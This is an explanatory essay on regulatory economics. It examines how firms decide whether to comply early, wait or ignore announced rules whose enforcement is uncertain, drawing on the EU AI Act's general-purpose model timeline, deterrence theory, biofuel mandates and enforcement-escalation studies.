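# How regulated firms respond to announced rules whose enforcement they doubt

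## What does it mean to doubt an announced rule?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. On 2 August 2025, it began requiring developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Nobody could fine them under the Act for failing to do so until 2 August 2026.

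An announced rule is a legal requirement that a government makes public before it binds or before anyone can punish a breach. A firm facing one has to decide how seriously to take a requirement that carries no punishment yet and may never carry one. Some firms prepare early. Others wait, hurry to act before the deadline, comply on paper, lobby against the rule or ignore it. What a firm does depends partly on how likely it thinks the rule is to be in force, and enforced, when it matters to the firm. That probability is the firm's enforcement belief.

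### From announcement to first penalty

After a government announces a rule, a legislature or agency has to adopt it, often with amendments. Firms then have a legal duty to comply from the application date, and a regulator can investigate and punish them from the enforcement date. The first penalty may come much later, or never.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were designed to apply a year before they could be enforced. Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies the chapter on these models from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes the year in between as a period when its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and discussed compliance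 with them. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model taken off the market. But the Commission still calls dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeps the other powers for cases where dialogue fails.

The enforcement date did not bring penalties. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and if the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model itself. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the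 Commission was still gathering information about safety incidents three months later, and the signatories of an open letter were urging it to go further, up to fines and removal from the market.

Older products often get an exemption or extra time to comply, which lawyers call grandfathering. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. The duty usually comes before the regulator's powers, but for these models the powers come a year before the duty.

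Regulators also publish guidance, which officially states what they expect but lacks the legal force of a rule. Two thresholds in the same FAQ illustrate the difference. Both measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The Act itself sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all, 10^23 FLOP, comes only from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission states that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A developer that used 10^24 FLOP to train a model could therefore dispute that the Act covers the model. But the Commission can fine the developer, and it has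 said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Four separate doubts

A manager who doubts a rule may have any of several things in mind, and they call for different evidence.

One is survival. A new government may repeal the rule, or a court may strike it down, before it ever costs anyone anything.

Firms may also doubt whether a rule will keep its date and its strength. Under the original calendar, preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026. Legislators then amended the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that already have their own safety rules, a year later than before. The delay bore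 out doubts about the date but not, so far, doubts about whether the rule would survive. Amendments can also make a law stricter. The same package added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

A firm may also doubt that the regulator will detect violations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* relays a finding by the group Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look too small for its task. The group recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Firms can also make violations harder to detect. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, discusses factories that could set up clean but useless areas so that an inspector who samples the site is less likely to find the illegal outlet.

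Last, a regulator may find a breach and not punish it. It may prefer to negotiate, or it may lose in court. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as saying that firms and others contested four out of every five of his decisions there. The regulator may also find, when it is time to punish, that carrying out its threat is no longer in its interest, which economists call time inconsistency.

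These doubts multiply. Suppose a firm gives the rule a 0.7 chance of surviving. If the rule survives, the firm sees a 0.7 chance that it keeps its date and strength. If it does, the firm sees a 0.5 chance that the regulator would detect a breach, and after detection a 0.5 chance of punishment. The enforcement belief is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1225,

or about 0.12. The firm holds no extreme view here. It thinks the rule will probably survive, and will probably arrive on time and intact if it does, and it still sees only about one chance in eight of a punishment for ignoring it. Better policing can repair only part of this. A regulator that caught and punished every breach would raise the figure to 0.49 and no further, because the remaining doubt is about what legislators and courts will do.

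Each probability in the calculation has to assume that the earlier steps turned out in the rule's favor. If the same election is the only threat to both the rule's survival and its date, and the firm puts the chance of a hostile result at 0.3, the chance of getting past both is 0.7, not 0.49, and the enforcement belief rises to about 0.18. The calculation also treats a late or weakened rule as no rule at all, which is too crude for the high-risk duties. A firm that prepared for August 2026 bore the cost of being sixteen months early, but much of the work may still be useful to it.

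Enforcement belief differs from credibility, which is the degree to which firms believe a regulator will do what it has announced. Even if the AI Office convinced every developer that it would use its powers fully, developers could still expect legislators to repeal the rule. Beliefs also differ between firms, so some managers in an industry may expect a rule to be enforced while others think it is a bluff.

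### The expected penalty

The usual way to turn such a belief into a decision comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay) treats lawbreaking like any other choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. Becker wanted the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as much as robbery, and economists soon applied it to regulated companies.

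Heyes gives the version for firms. Let *c* be the cost of complying, say by installing a filter. Let *a* be the probability of an inspection, which in this simple model always ends in a fine for a firm without the filter, and let *D* be the fine. The firm installs the filter if and only if

*c* ≤ *a* × *D*.

The expected penalty is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. Compliance costs differ between firms, so the share that complies is the share whose cost is at or below the expected penalty.

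Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is €10 million, and three firms would have to spend €1 million, €2 million and €4 million to comply. With a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.5 chance of punishment after it, the expected penalty is €2.5 million, and the two firms with the lower costs comply. If the firms also see only a 0.7 chance that the rule will survive, and a 0.7 chance that it will then apply on the announced date and at the announced strength, the expected penalty drops to about €1.2 million. The €2 million firm stops complying, although the fine and the inspectors have not changed.

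To win that firm back through the fine alone, the government would have to raise it to more than €16 million. On paper that is cheaper than hiring inspectors, but Heyes lists reasons why it often fails: statutes cap fines, very severe penalties that regulators rarely use look unfair, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. The AI Act has a cap too. With an enforcement belief of 0.12, a fine of 3% of turnover is worth less than 0.4% of turnover to a developer that looks at nothing else. (Removal from the European market could cost a developer far more than the fine, so this understates what is at stake.)

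The standard deterrence model, as *Certainty of Punishment* describes it, assumes that potential offenders know the likelihood and severity of punishment before they act. With an announced rule nobody knows either, and in some cases the regulator has no enforcement record from which to estimate them. The model also leaves out managers who comply because they think they should, or because they fear for the firm's reputation. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, concluded from a survey of US firms that most were already complying with environmental law for various reasons besides news of penalties against others. If that is right, a firm's compliance is weak evidence that it expects enforcement.

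### Why beliefs are hard to measure

Researchers would most like to explain the anticipatory response, a change in a firm's behaviour that a rule causes before anyone can enforce it. If an AI developer wrote its technical documentation in March 2026 because of the AI Act, that was an anticipatory response, even though the duty already applied. The same work in October 2026, when the rule could be enforced, would be ordinary compliance. Anticipatory responses also include actions other than compliance, such as rushing out a product ahead of the deadline or hiring lobbyists. A developer that would have written the documentation anyway, because its customers wanted it, has not responded to the rule. To tell whether the rule caused a change, researchers need some comparison, for instance with similar firms that the rule doesn't cover.

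A firm's belief about enforcement is even harder to observe than its response to the rule. Direct measurements are rare because firms seldom write down a probability of enforcement and have little reason to publish one. The best early attempt is Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). Between 1988 and 1990, their team interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes, which had recently come under 31 new federal standards. The researchers chose small organisations because the head of a nursing home usually had the final say on compliance, whereas in a large company the decision may rest with middle managers whose views never reach the top.

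The interviewers asked each executive to suppose that the home kept failing six standards. The executives estimated how likely the government was to find out and, if the home left the failures uncorrected for a year, how likely each sanction was and how badly it would hurt. On average, they put the probability of detection by the federal government at 0.76. They put the probability of then losing all federal funding at 0.42, and that of each other sanction at just under 0.6. Multiplying the averages for detection and loss of funding gives roughly a one-in-three chance of losing all funding. Braithwaite and Makkai, who had spent long periods in the field, thought these expectations unrealistically high. They also admitted that a minority of executives had trouble with the questions and said they were only guessing.

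A comparison of the executives' answers with their homes' compliance found partial support for an effect of perceived detection and none for the perceived likelihood or severity of sanctions. This counts against the expected-penalty formula, especially since the setting was chosen to suit it, but does not refute it, because guesses are noisy and noise can hide real effects. The interviews also took place after the inspections, so a home's result could have shaped its executive's answers, although no home had yet faced formal action under the new standards.

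To avoid having to measure real beliefs about future penalties, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) asked environmental managers at US facilities under the Clean Water Act what they would do in an invented situation. The limitation is that their answers describe hypothetical choices. Thornton and colleagues telephoned 233 firms in industries where the EPA had recently won a significant penalty and asked what they had heard. About 89% of respondents could recall some enforcement action against another firm, but only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, so many had formed their beliefs about enforcement without knowing about the most relevant case.

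Most research uses proxies for firms' beliefs, and each has a weakness. Regulators' budgets and staff numbers help predict whether violations will be detected, but they are little help in predicting whether a rule will survive, and a small office may be enough to watch a few large developers. When enforcement powers start later than the rule, as in the AI Act's year without fines, researchers can compare behaviour before and after the powers begin. But firms know that date in advance, and if they prepare for it, the comparison will understate the effect of enforcement. Changes to a rule's dates come closest to a shock to belief. But a postponement also gives firms more time, whatever they believe, and its causes can affect them directly. Lawfare reported that the Commission tied its proposal to delay the high-risk duties to whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready. A firm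 that stopped work on hearing of the delay may have lost faith in the rule, or may have been waiting for the standards.

Compliance is often poorly measured too. Heyes points out that official statistics usually count a firm as compliant until someone shows otherwise. He cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, which estimated that only 3% of the sites recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

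## When does it pay a firm to comply early, wait or ignore the rule?

Researchers can rarely observe what a firm believes about enforcement, but they can work out what the firm should do under a given belief. Let *q* be the firm's estimate of the probability that the rule survives and a regulator enforces it. The chance that the regulator then catches and punishes this particular firm is separate, because a firm that complies late can still escape punishment.

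### A worked example

Suppose a firm can prepare now for €10 million. If it waits and the regulator then confirms that it will enforce the rule, catching up costs €20 million, perhaps because the firm has to pay for rushed work and stop production in the meantime. If the government drops the rule, waiting has cost the firm nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 20*q*, and the firm should prepare only if

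10 < 20*q*, or *q* > 0.5.

A firm that puts the chance of enforcement, *q*, at 0.4 should wait, although it takes the rule quite seriously. The threshold for preparing early depends on the costs. If catching up cost €12.5 million, the firm would prepare only if it were more than 80% sure of enforcement. A regulator can make a rule much more believable without changing what the firm does. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on this firm, but the smaller rise from 0.45 to 0.55 leads it to prepare early.

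Now suppose that the firm can recover €3 million of its spending if the government drops the rule, say by selling the equipment. Preparing then costs 10 if the regulator enforces the rule and 7 if the rule disappears, or 7 + 3*q* on average. The firm prepares if

7 + 3*q* < 20*q*, or *q* > 7/17,

which is about 0.41. A firm with a belief of 0.45 now prepares, although it thinks no better of the rule than before. Only the money that it can't get back counts against acting early.

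Next, take the resale value away again and let the firm consider never complying. If enforcement begins, it faces a 40% chance of a €30 million penalty, so the expected penalty is €12 million. That is less than the €20 million for catching up, so a firm that has not prepared by then never will. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 12*q*, and the firm prepares only if

10 < 12*q*, or *q* > 10/12,

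which is about 0.83. Weak policing after the enforcement date has undone preparation before it, even for a firm that is 80% sure the date will hold.

The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of euros, at four levels of belief.

| *q* | Prepare now | Prepare now, 3 recoverable | Wait, then catch up | Never comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
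| 0.45 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.60 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 10.8 |

At 0.6, a firm that would never knowingly break the law prepares, while one willing to break it does nothing. An outsider who sees the second firm's inaction can't tell whether it is waiting for news or has already decided to ignore the rule.

The regulator could bring the threshold back to 0.5 by raising the expected penalty to €20 million, either with a €50 million fine or by punishing two violators in three. It could also leave the fine alone and order every violator it catches to comply. A violator would then face a 40% chance of paying the €30 million fine plus €20 million to catch up, for the same expected penalty of €20 million. Tougher enforcement than this would not make the firm prepare any earlier, because the firm could always catch up for €20 million. If the expected penalty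 were below €10 million, the firm would not prepare even if it were certain of enforcement.

Firms can also comply in part. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) considers a factory that chooses how far to exceed a legal discharge limit. If it breaks the limit, it pollutes up to the point where cleaning up one more unit would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. If the fine is the same for small and large breaches, even a heavy one gives such a factory no reason to stay close to the limit.

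### The option value of waiting

A firm that waits to comply keeps its money until it knows more. Economists call the benefit of doing so the option value of waiting because the firm, like the owner of a financial option, can buy later but doesn't have to. The standard treatment is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In their theory, a firm may do better to postpone a project that looks profitable on average, because investing today gives up the chance to avoid a loss if the news is bad.

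In the first version of the example, waiting saves the firm €10 million if the rule is dropped and costs it an extra €10 million if the rule is enforced. These balance at a belief of 0.5. More generally, if catching up is the firm's only alternative to preparing, the threshold is

money lost if the rule is dropped ÷ (money lost if the rule is dropped + extra cost of being late).

With €3 million recoverable, this gives 7 ÷ (7 + 10), or 0.41, as before. If the firm could recover everything, it would prepare at any belief above zero.

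Doubt therefore holds back irreversible spending most. Suppose a firm has a belief of 0.3 and is considering two preparations, each costing €10 million now or €20 million later. One is a purpose-built filter that nobody else would buy, with a threshold of 0.5. The other is general equipment that the firm could resell for €8 million, with a threshold of about 0.17. The firm buys the equipment and puts off the filter. An observer who looked only at the filter would conclude that the firm expected the rule to fail, but would conclude the opposite from the equipment alone.

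Waiting has this value only if the firm learns something useful before it has to act. A firm that needs three years to build a plant can't wait for a confirmation that comes one year before the deadline, unless it is prepared to pay fines or stop selling for the two years after the deadline.

Some firms can also invest in the expectation that a rule will be weakened or repealed. The Conversation's *Policy uncertainty discourages innovation and hurts the environment* describes three options for US carmakers unsure whether fuel-economy standards will last: invest in efficient vehicles, move towards less efficient ones expecting the government to relax the standards, or make little new investment in either. A factory for less efficient cars is also hard to undo, so doubt about the standards can delay that investment as well as investment in compliance.

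### Biofuel mandates that the regulator can waive

A 2007 American energy law is an example of a rule under which firms had to decide whether to invest early, knowing that the regulator might relax it. The law required fuel companies to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel, made from the woody parts of plants, in 2010 and 16 billion gallons in 2022. The EPA had to cut any year's requirement to the volume it expected producers to supply, if that was lower. In March 2010, it cut that year's requirement to 5 million gallons. It kept the requirement close to zero over the next two years, according to Meyer and Thompson's *How Do Biofuel Use Mandates Cause Uncertainty?* (2012).

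*Investment in Cellulosic Biofuel Refineries* (Miao, Hennessy and Babcock, 2012) models how such a waiver affects investors. The working paper (Miao, Hennessy and Babcock, 2010) sets out the steps. Investors can build a refinery in the first period or wait until the second, when they learn the price of the fuel. They cannot recover the construction cost, which is the same for every refinery, but some refineries are cheaper to run. Each gallon carries a tradable credit, which fuel companies need to prove that they have met the mandate, so a refinery earns the price of the fuel plus the price of the credit.

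Suppose a refinery costs 6 to build and 4 to run, and its fuel sells for only 1 in the second period. If the mandate is fixed and meeting it requires one more such refinery, the credit price has to rise to 9 to cover the rest of the cost of building and running it. If the EPA can instead lower the mandate to what existing refineries produce, the credit price only has to rise to 3, which keeps those refineries open. An investor who built early then covers the running cost but recovers none of the 6 spent on construction.

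The credits therefore don't help an investor who was undecided about building early. If each refinery's cost per gallon is constant, the model predicts the same amount of early construction under a waivable mandate as under no mandate. Refineries with lower running costs earn more in bad years, because the credit price must be high enough to keep the plant with the highest running costs open, but their owners would have built anyway.

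The result can also apply to laws without a waiver clause. Miao and colleagues observe in a footnote that if investors do not find a strict mandate credible, they will expect a waiver whenever production falls short and will act as if the law provided for one.

The prediction changes if a refinery's cost per gallon rises with its output. The credit price then has to cover the cost of the most expensive gallon, which leaves a profit on the cheaper ones even when fuel prices are low. In one example in the working paper, where high and low fuel prices are equally likely, about 29% of potential investors build early without a mandate and all of them do with a waivable one. The journal version concludes more cautiously that a waivable mandate may increase early investment in this case, though by less than a firm mandate would.

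In the model, a firm mandate adds nothing if investors already expect high fuel prices. If the government sets the mandate only moderately above what investors would have built anyway, no stable outcome exists, because too many investors build when they expect a shortage and too few build when they expect none.

The model has not been tested against refinery data, and its investors are refinery owners, whereas the law binds the fuel companies that buy from them. *Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Investment in Second Generation Biofuels* reports that producers made 6 million gallons in 2013 against a target of 1 billion, although standard profitability studies routinely found that a new refinery would pay for itself. The model's option value of waiting would explain this gap, but so would profitability studies that were too optimistic.

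Technology is another explanation. *Mandates and the Incentives for Innovation* points out that corn ethanol, made with mature technology, met its targets, while the cellulosic targets depended on technology that engineers had yet to develop. Miao and colleagues themselves suggest that low prices and high construction costs may have ruled out commercial refineries in early 2010 whatever the EPA did. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, put the investment shortfall from regulatory delay at $13.7 billion in *Estimating Chilled Investment for Advanced Biofuels Due to RFS Uncertainty* (2015). Its industry stood to gain from firm mandates, so the estimate needs independent support.

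### Power companies that invested anyway

Studies of other industries have found firms that did not wait. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) examined companies that together produced 80% of Germany's electricity. The companies were uncertain about the EU's emissions trading scheme, which requires power stations to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The study found that they did not necessarily postpone investment, and traced this to three motives: securing resources that would help them compete, using resources that complemented the investment, and relieving pressure from other institutions.

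Each motive changes the costs in the worked example. A company that might lose a scarce site to a rival faces a higher cost of catching up. If the investment also makes its existing plants more valuable, the company recovers some of the money even if the rule is weakened, as it would if it could resell the investment. Outside pressure makes waiting more expensive. The finding therefore does not refute the theory of option value, but it shows that the theory predicts little until someone has measured these costs, because almost any decision looks rational if a researcher can add costs afterwards.

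The case study is less relevant to doubted rules than one would expect from its title. The trading scheme began in 2005, so the companies probably had more doubt about how strict it would become than about whether it would exist. The study also cannot establish how much the companies would have invested without uncertainty, because it only covers firms that faced it.

Some German firms did wait. *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (Clean Energy Wire, 2017) reports a survey by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research in which 9.1% of companies said they had postponed investment because of energy policy. The figure was 36.2% among companies with annual turnover above €50 million. Larger companies may have more big, irreversible projects to postpone, and they may also have more to gain from saying that policy is hurting them.

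In *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, Schwark (2009) acknowledges that researchers have not settled whether regulatory uncertainty hampers investment or prompts it. He recommends using options theory to identify when investing early pays.

### Harrington's puzzle

The worked example assumes strong enforcement, with 40% of violators punished by a fine three times the cost of preparing. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described much weaker enforcement of US environmental rules. As Heyes summarises it, the EPA almost always chose not to pursue the violations it saw, and the penalty a pursued violator could expect was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a good deal of the time. If they had only compared the cost of compliance with the expected penalty, most of them would have ignored the rules.

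Some of this compliance may exist only in the official records. Heyes cites an estimate by the US Congress's auditor that 65% of regulated sites might be breaking air pollution limits. Even if that estimate is right, about a third of sites were complying, more than such small penalties can easily explain.

Harrington's answer was that the regulator watches past violators more closely and fines them more heavily, so a firm has a reason to return to good standing. Suppose compliance costs a factory €100,000 a year. If the factory violates the rule while in good standing, the regulator catches it once in five years on average and fines it €50,000, so violating costs €10,000 a year. Once caught, the factory goes on a watch list, where violating carries a 40% chance each year of a €200,000 fine, or €80,000 a year on average. It stays on the list until it has complied for five years.

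Complying while on the list and violating while off it costs the factory less over time than always violating, even though compliance costs more than that year's expected penalty in any single year, including years on the list. A factory that follows this plan spends about half its time in each state and pays an average of €55,000 a year, while one that always violates ends up paying €80,000 a year.

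Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this mechanism in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them compliant. Their behaviour changed less sharply between the groups than Harrington's model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the difference by assuming that people calculate imperfectly.

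One rival explanation is that managers overestimate the risk of punishment. In 1998 Heyes knew of no good survey evidence for this, although Braithwaite and Makkai had judged Australian nursing-home executives' expectations of punishment unrealistically high. Being prosecuted may also cost a firm much more than the fine. Heyes cites an estimate that damage to reputation made up 86% of the total penalty for environmental prosecutions in the US. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman propose that an agency that deals with the same company at several plants, or under several rules, may tolerate a violation in one place in exchange for better compliance in another. A researcher who studied only the second place would see no apparent reason for the firm to comply.

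The best evidence for Harrington's mechanism outside the laboratory comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of how US air pollution law is enforced. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more. In 2011, a Texas oil refinery received the label after a leak that released benzene. When it had another minor release the next year, its fine was double what it would have been without the label. The refinery lost the label only after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

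The working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) covers 107,705 plants between 2007 and 2013. Plants were in compliance 95.6% of the time, according to official records, and fines averaged about $180 per plant per quarter. Ordinary violators made a large investment in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters, and high priority violators did so in 17.5%. By the model's estimates, such an investment cost almost all plants the equivalent of a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.

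Blundell and colleagues simulated what would happen if the EPA treated all violators alike. If it collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, it would have to collect 519% more in fines. Under the existing system, doubling the fines for high-priority violators would cut the damage by only about 3%, so escalation already achieved most of the reduction it could.

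These figures come from simulations of policies the EPA never tried, and they rest on the assumption that plants correctly predict how the regulator will treat them. That assumption may be reasonable for a law with decades of inspections behind it, but it is less so for a new rule.

Escalation is also expensive for the regulator. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a threat against frequent violators stays credible only if the regulator keeps imposing costly penalties on them, whereas it seldom has to carry out a threat against firms that rarely offend. A watch list also does little to deter a firm that expects the rule to be repealed. The factory in the example pays an extra €20,000 a year to comply while on the list and gets nothing back until the five years are over, so violating is cheaper if its owner expects repeal before then.

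## Can shared disbelief make a rule unenforceable?

For some rules, what firms do before the deadline helps determine whether the regulator enforces the rule. If a whole industry reaches the deadline unprepared, the government may have to choose between waiving the rule and closing the industry. Each firm therefore has reason to consider what the others are planning.

### Why a government might back down

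The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the best-known account of time inconsistency in 1977. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government wants nobody to build, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere and the government would never have to act on it. Refusing to pay is the best policy when the government announces it, but once houses cover the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders can foresee this, so they build. They are safe because there are many of them, as a single house would probably not have changed the government's mind.

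*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) applied the idea to rules that firms can meet cheaply only by investing before the rules start. Kleit had US car regulation in mind. In 1975 Congress set fuel-economy standards for 1978 and later years, and carmakers began redesigning their cars. In 1984 and 1985 they asked for relief, which the government granted only as the affected model years were starting. If the government had refused, carmakers would have had no time to design new cars and would have had to change the mix of cars they sold, at a higher cost.

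In Kleit's model, a legislature sets a standard and assigns a bureau to enforce it. A committee of the standard's strongest supporters oversees the bureau and influences its budget, so the bureau always prefers to enforce. The executive (in practice the president) cares about the country as a whole and would grant relief whenever enforcement did more harm than good, but he may be too weak or too busy to overrule the bureau. The firm doesn't know whether he is strong or weak and can only estimate the probability that he is strong.

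Each of the model's two periods has three steps. The firm does some early work, the government confirms or lowers the standard, and the firm does the remaining work at the last minute.

In an example that uses Kleit's cost formulas with round numbers, each unit of improvement is worth 20 to the country, *F* units of early work cost *F*², and *H* units of last-minute work cost 2*H*². The best plan is 10 early units and 5 late ones, for a standard of 15, which costs 100 + 50 = 150 and is worth 300. If the firm does nothing early, meeting the standard takes 15 last-minute units and costs 2 × 15² = 450, so enforcing it would leave the country 150 worse off. If the executive instead cuts the standard to 5, the firm spends 50 on improvements worth 100, and the country gains 50. A strong executive will therefore cut the standard, and the firm will have paid 50 instead of 150.

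A firm certain of relief from a rule would do no early work to comply. Kleit calls this conclusion logical but apparently untrue, since US carmakers complained loudly in the 1970s and won some delay, but eventually installed pollution controls.

His explanation is that the firm can't be certain of relief. If the executive is weak, the bureau enforces the standard and the unprepared firm pays 450. A strong executive also has a reason to hide his strength. Once he grants relief, the firm knows he is strong, so it does no early work in the next period. In the example, relief benefits the country by twice the square of the firm's shortfall in early work, so it is worth 2 if the firm is one unit short and 200 if it is all ten units short. If the executive values the next period at 96% of this one, he loses at most 96 by revealing his strength. He therefore leaves the standard in place if the firm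 narrowly misses it, and always grants relief if the firm is seven or more units short.

A firm in this position either prepares fully or misses by a wide margin, because a narrow miss gains it nothing. Kleit's results show that, with the costs in the example, the firm prepares fully only if it puts the chance of a strong executive at 0.466 or less. The highest limit he reports is 0.545, for a case in which last-minute work costs no more than early work. When last-minute work costs six times as much, the limit falls to 0.426. Expensive last-minute work hurts a firm that is unprepared at the deadline, but it also makes enforcement more painful for the government, and the second effect is larger over this range. The limit falls much further if the executive cares little about the next period, perhaps because an election is close. In the example, it drops to 0.168 if the executive values the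 next period at about a fifth of this one.

Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" for such rules to work. He did not test the model on data, and he doubted the part in which the executive has to grant relief at random for middling shortfalls. The model also has only one firm. Kleit says the result carries over to an industry of identical firms, and that having many firms makes enforcement easier only if their costs differ. His firms share a disbelief because they all draw the same conclusion about the same executive, and none has to guess what the others will do.

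A government may also have no wish to enforce a rule that firms could easily meet. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Basu, Chau and Kanbur (2010) ask why governments pass minimum wages and then tolerate widespread violation. In their 2005 working paper's model, an employer faces so little competition for workers that it keeps both pay and employment too low. A well-chosen minimum wage would raise both if the government enforced it. The government announces the wage, the employer guesses how likely an inspection is and hires accordingly, and inspections begin only afterward. An employer caught underpaying has to make up the difference.

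Inspections happen after employers have finished hiring, so they create no jobs. They move money from employers to workers, and the government has to pay to carry them out. A government that cares only about efficiency therefore has no reason to inspect. Employers know this, so raising the official wage changes nothing. A government that also cares how income is distributed does have a reason to inspect, so employers take it more seriously and hire more people at higher pay. Its labour market can end up more efficient, even though it cares less about efficiency. It can also make the threat of inspection more credible by setting a higher official wage, because inspectors then recover more for each underpaid worker.

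Even that government might sometimes ignore violations to protect jobs. *Turning a "Blind Eye"?* (2021) used Italian labour force data and found that violations of minimum pay standards did raise employment, but by less than people usually think.

### Ten firms and two punishments

When a regulator can punish only a few firms at a time, each firm has to guess whether the others will comply. Suppose ten firms each face a compliance cost of 10 and a penalty of 30, and the regulator can punish two firms a year. If only one firm violates the rule, it is certain to pay 30, so it would rather comply. If all ten violate it, each has a one-in-five chance of punishment and expects to pay 6, which is less than the cost of complying, so each would rather violate.

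| Violators | Chance of punishment for each | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 6.0 |

The tipping point is six violators, where the expected penalty equals the cost of complying. If there are fewer, violators do better to comply, and their number shrinks towards zero. If there are more, the firms that still comply do better to stop. Full compliance and full violation can therefore each sustain themselves under the same law, fine and inspectors.

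A firm's choice here depends on what it expects the other nine to do. If it thinks each of them has a 60% chance of violating, independently of the rest, it is nearly indifferent between complying and violating. It would comply if it put that chance at 50%, but not at 70%. A rumour that the industry has stopped preparing could therefore be enough to make firms stop.

The number of firms the regulator punishes is a misleading measure of its strength. It punishes nobody when everyone complies, and two firms a year, the most it can, when everyone violates, though this deters no one. If it could punish four firms a year, a violator would expect to pay at least 12 whatever the others did, and all ten would comply. The regulator would then never use this capacity, which may make it hard to defend in a budget debate.

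Differences between firms can break the deadlock too. Suppose the ten firms' compliance costs are 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 14. The average is 9.5, hardly lower than before. If all ten violate, each still expects to pay 6, so the firm with a cost of 5 complies. With nine violators left, the expected penalty rises to 6.7, and the firm with a cost of 6 complies. The penalty then rises to 7.5, and the next firm follows. This continues until all ten comply. The process can start only if some firm has a cost below 6, and it continues only if each firm notices that the one before it has started complying.

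Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed such traps in 2009, mainly for crime. They argued that a period of concentrated punishment can tip a population from high to low violation, after which the authorities don't need to punish as much. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes Kleiman's method as warning potential violators and then punishing a few of them quickly and heavily. In the example, a regulator that announced the order in which it would punish violators could bring the ten firms into compliance two at a time, if the firms believed the announcement.

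A rule may be unenforceable if enforcing it would put more firms out of business than the government can tolerate, however many inspectors it has. Brouillat and Saint-Jean (2019), in *Dura lex sed lex*, simulate a market for dangerous chemicals in which the government enforces a ban only if enough firms would survive it, and otherwise postpones it. Repeated postponement weakens the threat, so firms have less incentive to develop substitutes. But combining the harshest ban with the strictest enforcement and the shortest deadline does not necessarily lead to the most enforced bans in the simulation. It can drive out firms that were trying different approaches, one of which might have led to a safer substitute.

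Bank regulation has a similar loop. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the US required large banks to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves up without harming the rest of the financial system, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them again. Robertson's *Blowing Hot Air* (2018) argues that rescues can continue because people do not believe they have ended. Shareholders who expect a rescue want their banks to be large and risky. That makes the next crisis more dangerous, and regulators are then more likely to pay for a rescue.

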